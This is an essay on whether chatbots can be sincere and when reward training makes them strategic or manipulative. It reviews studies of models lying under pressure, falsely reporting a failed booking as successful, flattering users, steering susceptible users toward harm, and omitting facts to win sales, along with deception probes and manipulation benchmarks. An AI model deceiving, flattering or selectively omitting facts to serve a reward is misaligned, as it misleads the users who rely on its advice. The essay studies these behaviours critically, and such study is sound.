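Some philosophers think an AI system can be something between a full speaker and a mere mouthpiece. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. The outputs of a model trained only to predict text lack this function, but those of a model tuned to give correct answers may acquire it.

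Butlin and Viebahn think that even the tuned model cannot be sanctioned. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training can make it respond to their verdicts, but losing credibility is not bad for it because it has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn compare it with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after users have pressed an error button several times. This matters for sincerity because the broker's client relies partly on the fact that he would be ashamed, or would lose business, if she caught him deceiving her.

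Williams and Bayne prefer to compare chatbots with toddlers. A small child whose parent asks what she did today may answer "zoo!", and it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went there. She only partly understands the word, her hearer's state of mind and the rules about truthfulness. Williams and Bayne see no need to pinpoint the day a child starts to assert things, and call such utterances proto-assertions. They put chatbots in the same category but credit them with different strengths. Chatbots can switch between reporting and storytelling, and they usually defend a statement when a user challenges it, or retract it when shown that it is wrong.

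This is the most plausible account of the assistant's claim about physiotherapy, since it explains why people disagree about whether chatbots assert anything, but it helps less with sincerity. If the toddler had really been to the park, we would assume that she had mixed up her words or her days rather than lied, because lying requires some grasp of what the hearer will believe. So a speaker may be able to make proto-assertions before it can be sincere or insincere.

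Scholars disagree about whether machines can make assertions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever recommend abstracting from the human features of assertion until the notion fits machines. The philosopher Neri Marsili holds that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. The linguist David Schlangen (2025) holds that only persons can assert, so chatbots produce "loose talk". He observes that anyone who accepts this premise but insists that chatbots assert would have to call them persons.

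The most radical denial comes in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, by the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye. If they are right, the assistant's sentence about the policy cannot even be false, which is hard to accept when the woman can look up the clause and see that the sentence misstates it. On the other side, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) repeats the question of why, if an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement is an assertion, the same announcement is not one when a computer makes it. A traveller learns her gate equally well from either. In Habermas's terms, the two announcements differ only when she has a reason to challenge what she hears, and she cannot do that over a loudspeaker.

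### Communication without minds

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who debated social theory with Habermas in a joint 1971 book, defined communication in a way that avoids these questions. Pütz and Esposito apply his definition to chatbots. On this view, people can communicate without sharing thoughts. Each is a black box to the other, and communication takes place when a receiver uses a message to produce thoughts of her own. A machine that does not think can take part as long as its replies are informative and fit the occasion.

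Pütz and Esposito support this with exchanges that go wrong. A user told GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke," and the model assumed that the violin had broken. When the user explained that he meant the other thing and now had small pieces of glass, the model apologised and wrote that a bottle had apparently been dropped. Nobody had dropped the bottle, but the model's advice about broken glass was usable. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the user does the understanding for both sides. Their examples come from an old model and would probably turn out differently today, but the theory doesn't depend on them, because it doesn't require human conversation partners to understand either.

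The theory explains well why people find chatbots useful, but it cannot describe the insurance client's complaint if she learns that the commission decided the recommendation, because she is not complaining that the message failed to prompt thoughts in her. Luhmann believed that sincerity cannot be communicated, because a speaker who assures others of it makes them wonder why she needs to. "I honestly think" often has this effect, whoever writes it. But the client can still tell whether an adviser's conduct bears out the assurance.

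### Comparing what a model writes with what is inside it

Testers can observe a chatbot's conduct more thoroughly than a person's, because they can repeat the same conversation with it hundreds of times. But a chatbot does little besides write. Magnus and colleagues told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130. It replied that it was really sorry, that their trust was important to it, and that it wanted to help make things right. A shop assistant who said this could refund the money or take more care next time. Copilot offered to look up the topic again, and a chatbot that keeps no record of a conversation cannot take more care in the next one.

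Researchers have therefore compared what a model writes on different occasions. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK, a test that asks models neutral questions to find out what each treats as true, and separately puts them under pressure to say something else, for example by giving them a company's reputation to protect. If a model contradicts its own neutral answer, the test counts this as a lie. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, and the leading models of the time often lied under pressure. The neutral answer is also only something the model wrote, so the test compares two texts. It is also hard to say who is lying, because an operator who tells a model to protect a company may be using it to deceive.

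Other researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In 2024 work described by Williams and Bayne, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns in the activity of two of Meta's models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne infer that such models probably have representations that are at least somewhat like beliefs. Other philosophers urge caution, but if the inference is sound, these models contain something that their words could misrepresent.

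In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. They then tested the probes on a Llama model in staged situations, such as concealing insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, a probe detected between 95% and 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still judged the method too weak to be a robust defence. Because a probe learns from human-labelled examples, it may respond to something that merely tends to accompany deception, such as playing a role.

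A sincere speaker also needs some access to her own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether several models would report concepts that researchers had planted in their internal activity. The researchers first told the models that someone might inject a "thought", and in control trials they injected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, sometimes reported an injection and correctly named the concept, for example "all caps". It did so immediately, so it could not have inferred the concept by rereading text the concept had already influenced. Some other models did this too, but less often.

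*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar design. The model is told that it will receive an injected thought on half of the trials, and a second model judges whether the reply reports one and whether it identifies the right word or a closely related one. Naming the word is much better evidence than saying yes, because a model that always claimed to detect something would be right half of the time but would hardly ever name the word.

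These experiments have limits that matter for sincerity. Detection worked only some of the time. In the "all caps" trial, Claude also described the injected thought as overly intense and standing out unnaturally, and the researchers suspect that it embellished because the prompt had prepared it to write this way. The same reply may therefore have contained both a well-founded report and an invented one, in the same confident tone. Even a model that notices a planted word may not know why it recommended an insurance plan, and research on unfaithful reasoning suggests that models often give an account of their answers that omits the cause.

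Suppose better tests overcame these limits and showed that the assistant's internal activity ranked a cheaper plan first while its text recommended a more expensive one. If a petrol pump measures 38 litres but displays 40, we blame the garage owner who rigged it. We would call the pump a liar only if we thought it could have admitted to 38 litres and chose not to. A language model comes closer to meeting that condition than a pump does, since a differently worded question may get it to name the cheaper plan. But the tests cannot determine whether the model was withholding that answer or simply writes different things in response to different prompts. They can give the client excellent evidence that someone has cheated her, as the pump's internal reading would for a motorist.

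### Whose pretence?

If nobody means "I honestly think it is the best one for you", the words seem to be a pretence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe in which users treat it as a speaker. Magnus and colleagues explain why this can be sensible. A friend who tells you to look just above Orion's belt uses a story about a hunter to direct you to some stars, and neither of you has to believe in the hunter. In the same way, the woman can treat the statement about physiotherapy as if someone had asserted it, then check the policy.

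They argue that this does not work for apologies, because a user who pretends that a chatbot is sorry learns only about the imaginary speaker. The same applies to "I honestly think". If the woman imagines an adviser who sincerely prefers this plan, she learns nothing about the plan. The phrase adds weight to the recommendation only if she takes it literally.

Make-believe also requires players who know that they are playing. Someone whose computer-game companion apologises for stealing from her knows that the apology is part of a game. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbot users generally know they are playing, at least in the middle of a conversation. They cite research in which users preferred apologies that contained explanations and expressions of empathy, which would be odd if everyone regarded the apologies as empty. Some users presumably play along knowingly, in which case the pretence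 is shared, like bluffing in poker, and deceives nobody.

When the user does not know about the pretence, the model can hardly be responsible for it, since a system that cannot mean what it says cannot pretend to mean it either. Responsibility then falls on the developers and the firm that deploys the assistant. They did not write the sentence, but they can train their system not to express convictions and feelings in the first person. The avowal test helps to decide when they are deceiving anyone. "I'm happy to help" would probably still work if users were told that nobody is happy, just as "Yours sincerely" still works in an official letter. "I honestly think it is the best one for you" would lose its point, because a client who knew that nobody had thought about her would hear only a recommendation.

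Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with the recorded "We apologize for the delay" that a bank plays to callers on hold. The recording is hardly heartfelt, but its "we" refers to the bank, which could hire more staff. The assistant's "I" refers to nobody the client could hold to the claim. In his 2024 article, Monti argues that the people who develop, use and spread such systems share responsibility for disclosing that a machine wrote a text and for checking its claims. An insurance firm could act on this by having its assistant write, "We compared twelve plans for price and back treatment, and this one came first." The client could ask to see the comparison, and the firm would have to produce it.

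## What training for persuasion does to a language model

An insurance firm can have its assistant explain the comparison behind each recommendation and still train it on completed sales. That training will change how the assistant describes the plans and what it leaves out, even if nobody at the firm wants to mislead anyone.

### A reward for sales

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving far from its starting point, since a model tuned on the reward alone may end up producing odd text that happens to score well. A model that strikes the best balance between the two gives each possible reply a probability that follows a standard formula:

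new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The number β sets the weight of the penalty for change, so the reward counts more when β is smaller.

Suppose the assistant can describe a plan accurately, as paying for ten sessions of physiotherapy a year, or inflate it, as taking care of back pain. Of the clients who read the accurate reply, 10% buy the plan, and of those who read the inflated one, 14% do. The reward is the chance of a sale, so it is 0.10 for the accurate reply and 0.14 for the inflated one. Before training, the assistant writes the inflated reply 20% of the time. With β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds of the inflated reply by exp(0.04/0.01), or about 55. Those odds were 1 to 4 and become about 14 to 1, so the assistant writes the inflated reply about 93% of the time after training.

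Training has turned an occasional exaggeration into the usual pitch because the exaggeration brings four more sales per hundred clients. The reward depends only on whether the client buys, not on whether the pitch is true or conceals anything. If a more careful description had sold to 14% of clients, training would have favoured it just as strongly.

Developers can penalize inaccuracy. If they subtract 0.05 from the reward of any inaccurate reply, the inflated reply's reward drops to 0.09, just below the accurate one's, and after training the assistant writes the inflated reply only about 8% of the time. But the penalty depends on checkers catching the inaccuracy. If they catch only half of the inflated replies, the average penalty is 0.025, and the assistant still writes them about 53% of the time.

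A penalty for inaccuracy also does not discourage omissions. Suppose the assistant starts out writing the accurate reply 75% of the time, the inflated one 20%, and a selective one 5%. Every sentence in the selective reply is true, but it leaves out that the plan excludes surgery, and 13% of its readers buy. Training with the full penalty cuts the inflated reply to 4% and raises the selective one to 55%. Like the broker who hides his commission, the assistant would then rarely say anything false, but more than half of its replies would leave out the exclusion.

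Real training only approximates the formula, because a model has countless possible replies and developers can sample only a few. The calculation gives the direction in which a reward pushes a model, but experiments are needed to determine how far it pushes real systems and whether false statements are what persuades people.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models told to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Averaged over all the versions they tested, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points.

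Two widely feared causes of persuasive power mattered less than expected. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6. The model's instructions made more difference. Telling it to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction.

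To tune models for persuasion, the researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted shift. This selection can have much the same effect as the formula, although it leaves the model that writes the drafts unchanged. If one draft in five is inflated and the scorer always prefers inflated drafts, a participant shown the top-scoring draft of twelve will see an inflated reply 93% of the time.

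With open models from Meta's Llama family, the procedure added 2.3 points of persuasion, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The smallest of these models, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their drafts may be too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

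Training for persuasion did not always make models less accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, but the models became no more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. This fall, which accompanied ordinary product development, was much larger than the 2.2-point fall in the Llama models. The researchers could not see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they could not say which change was responsible.

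The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fact-checking rated 62% of them accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were rated accurate.

The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the insurance example, by contrast, the exaggeration itself sells the plan. If falsehoods are mostly a by-product of producing many claims quickly, developers could penalise them without losing much persuasiveness. But a developer who looks only at persuasion has no reason to do so. In the combinations of model, instruction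 and tuning that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate.

### Against expert persuaders

None of this shows how such models compare with professional persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared commercial models with several groups of people in typed conversations about British policy. They told the models to persuade by providing information, and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

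| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

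The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

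In Habermas's terms, a hearer can contest each of those 37 claims, but a reader testing them all in 15 minutes would have less than 30 seconds for each. Participants were poor even at telling honest partners from dishonest ones, since the share of false claims a partner made was almost unrelated to whether they thought the partner had lied or made things up. The speaker's warranty is therefore of little use to hearers who cannot tell when to call on it.

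Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or readers may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That inference would be poor if the system could have listed as many claims for the opposite view, and a reader who realised this would probably give the list less weight. The number of claims would then fail the test for rhetorical devices.

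The AI's advantage extended to donations. After talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising funds for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The researchers think the real-world effect will depend on how often people have such conversations.

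### Sales, votes and attention

Training on purchases or votes is closer to what a firm or a campaign would do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the choices of simulated audiences. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronics product from its description. GPT-4o mini, playing twenty customers with different personalities, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for candidates and with social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o then looked for statements that misrepresented the source material.

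The table gives the results for models that were also trained to predict what the audience thought of each text.

| Task | Model | Choices won against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
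| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The flags rose in every row except the last, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In the sales task, a trained model won 56% of choices against its untrained version. El and Zou describe such gains as increased sales, but they only show which of two pitches was preferred. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

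The increases in false statements are often small in absolute terms. For Qwen's sales pitches, the increase is about four in 1,024, and the pitches hardly sold better than before. Some of the errors are also unlikely to have persuaded anyone. One trained model wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Another error may have been more persuasive, since a customer might well prefer a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", a material the product description did not mention. El and Zou's results could therefore mean that training rewarded particular falsehoods, as the formula describes, or that it made the models generally less careful with their sources, which the formula does not cover.

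### When the reward is approval

Chatbot developers often care more about whether users like a reply than whether it sells anything. Rewarding approval can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. If a user clicks thumbs-up more often when a model praises her business plan than when it points out a flaw, training on those clicks will favour praise, just as training on sales favours exaggerated pitches.

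Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told of an error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

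The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but instead steered users away from booking, which was harder for the checking model to detect. Similarly, in the insurance example, a penalty for inaccuracy does not stop the selective pitch.

A model can also treat some users worse than others. In conversations that resembled therapy, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users likely to approve of encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the others sensible advice. This can happen because the formula applies separately to each message. If a message contains signs that its writer will approve of bad advice, training makes bad advice more likely in reply to that message without changing the replies to other messages.

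An average test score can miss this. In the experiment with 2% of users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, like the broker who believes his pitch.

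All the users in this study were language models, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training can do if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an earlier post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may approve an encouraging reply about leaving her job and think differently a month later, but a reward based on her click cannot reflect that.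 In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. These posts are the company's own account, and they confirm that the problem can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone corrects it.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests manipulation in conversations of several turns, and scores sycophancy in answers separately from sycophancy in feedback, each from 0 to 10. Across 13 models, sycophancy in feedback averaged above 3 and was among the most common strategies tested, while sycophancy in answers averaged below 1. This suggests that current models seldom change their answers to please a user but readily praise or validate what she tells them.

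### How to score manipulation

CogManip defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses a person's rational deliberation to steer her towards the manipulator's goals. It divides manipulation into fifteen strategies in three groups. The first group targets the user's beliefs, for example through invented facts or false claims to authority. The second targets her feelings, through flattery, false urgency or emotional blackmail. In the third, the model hides its aims, for instance by pretending to agree with her or to be less capable than it is.

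In each scenario, a person asks for advice or support, for example on how to invest a pension. The researchers wrote a few scenarios, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generate many more, and kept 1,000 after screening. Each includes an instruction that only the assistant sees and that sets its main objective. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. At each turn, the model under test writes hidden thoughts and a reply, and another copy of GPT-4o reads both and scores each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Four models averaged above 30, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored clearly lower.

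The judge also rated the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well she kept to her own judgement. Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance (correlation −0.89). GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, so this is weak evidence of how people would react.

Several of the strategies fit Habermas's concept well. An assistant that invents a fact while appearing to advise someone raises a claim to truth that it cannot redeem. The third group fits best, because feigned agreement conceals an orientation towards success. Emotional blackmail is more doubtful, since the user may recognize the tactic, as the son does when his mother tries to make him feel guilty. Habermas also does not require that the manipulator disturb the victim's reasoning. The truthful broker's client reasons well from what he tells her, and a judge who saw only his words would find little to score as manipulation.

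Reading a model's hidden thoughts partly solves this problem, much as reading the broker's diary would expose him. But models often leave the real cause of an answer out of their written reasoning, so an assistant could favour the plan with the highest commission without mentioning the commission in its thoughts.

The scores for concealment also changed unexpectedly. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and fostering dependence fell, but its scores for deception and pretended weakness rose. Yue and colleagues think more cautious wording may explain the increase. If so, the judge sometimes scores caution as concealment, and the scores closest to Habermas's idea of manipulation are among the least reliable in the test.

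When the researchers instead told DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer the user towards a particular choice or make her more dependent, emotional blackmail and dependence rose and the user's resistance fell. GPT-5.4's effect on the user hardly changed under either instruction. The researchers know the hidden objective, so they could also apply the avowal test by rerunning the same conversation, telling the simulated user at the start what the assistant had been told to achieve, and seeing whether she still followed its advice.

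## Does the training objective make a conversational system strategic?

Suppose someone reran the insurance assistant's conversations in this way, and clients who learned at the start that the firm had trained it on sign-ups mostly ignored its advice. Many people would say that nobody needed to run the test, because the training had already settled the matter. They could argue as follows:

1. Training selected the assistant's ways of replying for their effects on hearers.
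2. Its replies are therefore means to those effects.
3. It presents itself as a partner who seeks an understanding with the user.
4. Anyone who uses replies as means to an effect, while appearing to seek an understanding, acts strategically under cover.
5. So the assistant acts strategically under cover in every conversation.

The general rule about acting under cover follows Habermas closely, but it establishes only concealed strategic action. Manipulation also requires that somebody know about the deception. Training for persuasion can fail. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, the models became no more persuasive. Where such training succeeds, it does select for persuasive responses, but we can be much less sure what this implies about the means the model uses to persuade.

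### From selection to aim

People's habits also have causes that are not their aims. Friendliness may have spread because friendly ancestors left more descendants, but a woman who comforts a friend is not trying to have more children. A brokerage that dismisses its worst sellers every year may keep an honest broker because his clients recommend him to their relatives, but he gives honest advice because he thinks people deserve it.

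According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward during training. The system may still not do it, because it had too little data or settled on another way of scoring well. Conversely, a model can pick up manipulative habits from the internet text it learned from, even if nothing in its training rewarded them.

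The comparison with people has limits, however. Evolution shaped general human capacities in surroundings very unlike ours, whereas training on sign-ups adjusts the assistant's replies in the same kind of conversation it will later have with clients. The honest broker also had his convictions before the firm looked at his sales, and they explain what he does when honesty would lose him a sale. Developers may also have rewarded the assistant for honesty earlier, but training on sign-ups changes its behaviour specifically in the cases where honesty would lose a sale.

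So the training makes it likely that the assistant's replies serve sales, but we need a way to tell whether the assistant uses its replies as means to that end. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They leave open whether such a system has a mind. They also cite a proposal by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who count as agents those systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently.

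Suppose the assistant often mentions physiotherapy because that used to sell plans, and then a newspaper scandal makes clients distrust the offer. If the assistant detects their doubts and switches to dental cover, it was using physiotherapy as a means to a sale. If it keeps praising physiotherapy until the firm retrains it, it has only a habit that used to sell plans. In that case the firm and its training runs adapt to what clients will buy, so the aim of making a sale is easier to find in them than in the model.

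It also matters whether the system is scored on each reply or on the whole conversation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but that one optimised over many steps might. Similarly, if the firm scores an assistant on the sale at the end of a long conversation, the assistant can learn to begin with sympathetic questions about the client's back because they make the later pitch more effective. Scoring each reply separately makes this less likely.

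### Several objectives at once

Developers who train an assistant to sell usually also reward accuracy and helpfulness, and a firm may care whether its clients are still satisfied a year later. Human advisers have mixed aims too, as Habermas's critics pointed out. A system with several objectives might therefore seem partly communicative.

Whether the training objective makes a conversational system strategic depends on what the system does when its objectives conflict. Suppose a firm's plan suits 80 of every 100 people who ask its assistant about it. Everyone signs up if the assistant recommends the plan, and nobody does if it advises against it. None of the 80 cancels, but half of the other 20 do. Training gives the assistant 1 point for each sign-up and subtracts *c* points for each cancellation. Recommending the plan to someone it does not suit then scores 1 − *c*/2 on average, and advising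 against it scores 0.

If the penalty for a cancellation is 1 point, the bad recommendation scores 0.5, so training favours recommending the plan to everyone. If the penalty is 3 points, the bad recommendation scores −0.5, and training favours recommending the plan only to the 80 clients. Both assistants give these 80 clients the same good advice. But the assistant trained with the lower penalty would have recommended the plan to them whatever they needed, so they are in the same position as the client of the truthful broker who hides his commission.

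The assistant with the higher penalty bases its advice on what suits the client, but only because the firm's penalty outweighed any gain from bad advice. A human broker who was honest for this reason might start cheating once the penalty ended, whereas the assistant would go on giving good advice until the firm retrained it. In this respect it is more like someone who is honest by habit than someone who calculates.

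### Who has the aim?

An assistant can also steer people without any training for the purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American readers of e-books each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Other participants chatted with one of five leading models. When the model showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% picked one. When the researchers instructed the model to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2% did.

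Here the aim came from the instruction. Without the instruction, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same language. Because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, a model cannot have favoured them for the merits it mentioned.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives, but no instructions about tactics, steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. So the operator, the firm that deploys a model, may choose the end while the model finds the means. The developer also has a part, since it decides which instructions its model will follow or refuse.

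In Habermas's terms, an operator who gives such an instruction and passes the model off as an impartial adviser is manipulating the users. In one condition, Salvi and colleagues explicitly told the models to hide that they were persuading anyone. Fewer people then chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% of participants said they had noticed any bias. The researchers told all participants about the persuasion afterwards.

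The aim is harder to assign when nobody wanted the result. A developer who rewards replies that users like may get an assistant that flatters them, even if the developer never wanted that. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave in unforeseen ways. They also mention the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a person can manipulate without being aware of intending to, as long as she intends to reach her goal and is reckless about how. Her description fits a firm that rewards its assistant for sign-ups and never checks what it tells people.

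A firm may check its assistant carefully and still miss that it steers a client towards a sale while she takes it for an adviser. If nobody involved has deceived themselves, this is neither manipulation nor systematically distorted communication, and Habermas has no name for it. If a tester later reports the steering and the firm leaves the assistant unchanged, the case becomes manipulation because the firm now knows.

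### Orientation without an attitude

Habermas defined an orientation as an attitude of the actor. If language models have no attitudes, as Monti's view of them as linguistic machines suggests, they cannot be oriented towards success either, and it would be a mistake to call the assistant strategic.

A functional account avoids the problem because it requires only a stable disposition. On this view, the assistant is oriented towards sign-ups if it reliably steers conversations towards them and the client's reasons have little effect on where it steers. This fits Habermas's later emphasis on structure, since a tester can check whether a client's good objection changes the recommendation without deciding what, if anything, the assistant intends.

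Monti also reports that the values a model expresses vary erratically with language and context, which casts doubt on the stability of such dispositions. Some researchers therefore suggest thinking of a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, one or another of which a given prompt brings out, rather than as an individual with its own values. This is a good objection to calling a model strategic in general, but a weaker one to calling it strategic under particular instructions, because those are part of the context. Salvi and colleagues found that all five models they tested steered buyers when instructed to, with no significant differences between the models.

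The functional account does not assign blame, which is appropriate if the system does not know what it is doing. It also does not require the system to say anything false, since a speaker can use a true statement strategically, as the broker who hides his commission does. Salvi and colleagues found that fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The models mostly steered people through their descriptions of the other books, so a reader could have checked every sentence about the sponsored book and found nothing wrong. The models added caveats to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones, or described them briefly and flatly.

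### Four tests

We can test whether a system is disposed to act strategically by checking whether it behaves as Habermas expects of someone trying to reach an understanding. A system that does so would withdraw claims shown to be false, accept a considered no, volunteer reasons against its own goal, and still persuade people who know that goal.

| Test | How to run it on the insurance assistant | What training on sign-ups would favour |
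|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a false claim | Quote the policy against one error that helps the sale and one that hurts it | Conceding both, since few clients buy from an assistant that denies what they can read |
| Accepts a considered no | Turn the plan down for a good reason, and in another run for a bad one | Trying again after either, unless clients leave when pressed |
| Volunteers reasons against its goal | Pose as a client who may need back surgery, which the plan excludes | Leaving out the exclusion |
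| Keeps its effect once the goal is stated | Tell half of the clients that the firm trained it on sign-ups | Nothing in particular, if no client knew this during training |

Giving up a false claim is weak evidence of good faith, because an assistant can concede a point and go on selling. It may also concede every claim, true or false, as the early chatbot did when a user asked whether it was sure. We learn more by comparing how it handles errors in each direction. If it promptly corrects a claim that made the plan look worse than it is, but defends one that made the plan look better, its behaviour depends on what helps the sale. If it resists correcting both errors equally, that shows stubbornness rather than an effort to sell.

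A considered refusal is one that the client can explain. Suppose the woman says she already gets physiotherapy through her husband's employer, so the plan would add nothing. A friend who had recommended the plan would drop the recommendation, or ask whether the employer's scheme will last. The sales assistant may just move on to the discount that ends on Friday. But even a good friend would keep trying if she refused because the insurer's logo was ugly, so the assistant's persistence counts against it only if that persistence is the same whatever reason she gives.

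The most informative test for this assistant is whether it volunteers reasons against the sale, because doing so directly reduces sales. In the earlier calculation, not mentioning that the plan excluded surgery brought in three more sales per hundred clients. A tester can ask the assistant about a rival's plan with the same exclusion. If it mentions the exclusion only for the rival's plan, it can warn people but does so selectively. Williams and colleagues found this kind of omission in a model that advised simulated users on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The users tended to rate the conversation highly if they went ahead and enjoyed it, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences.

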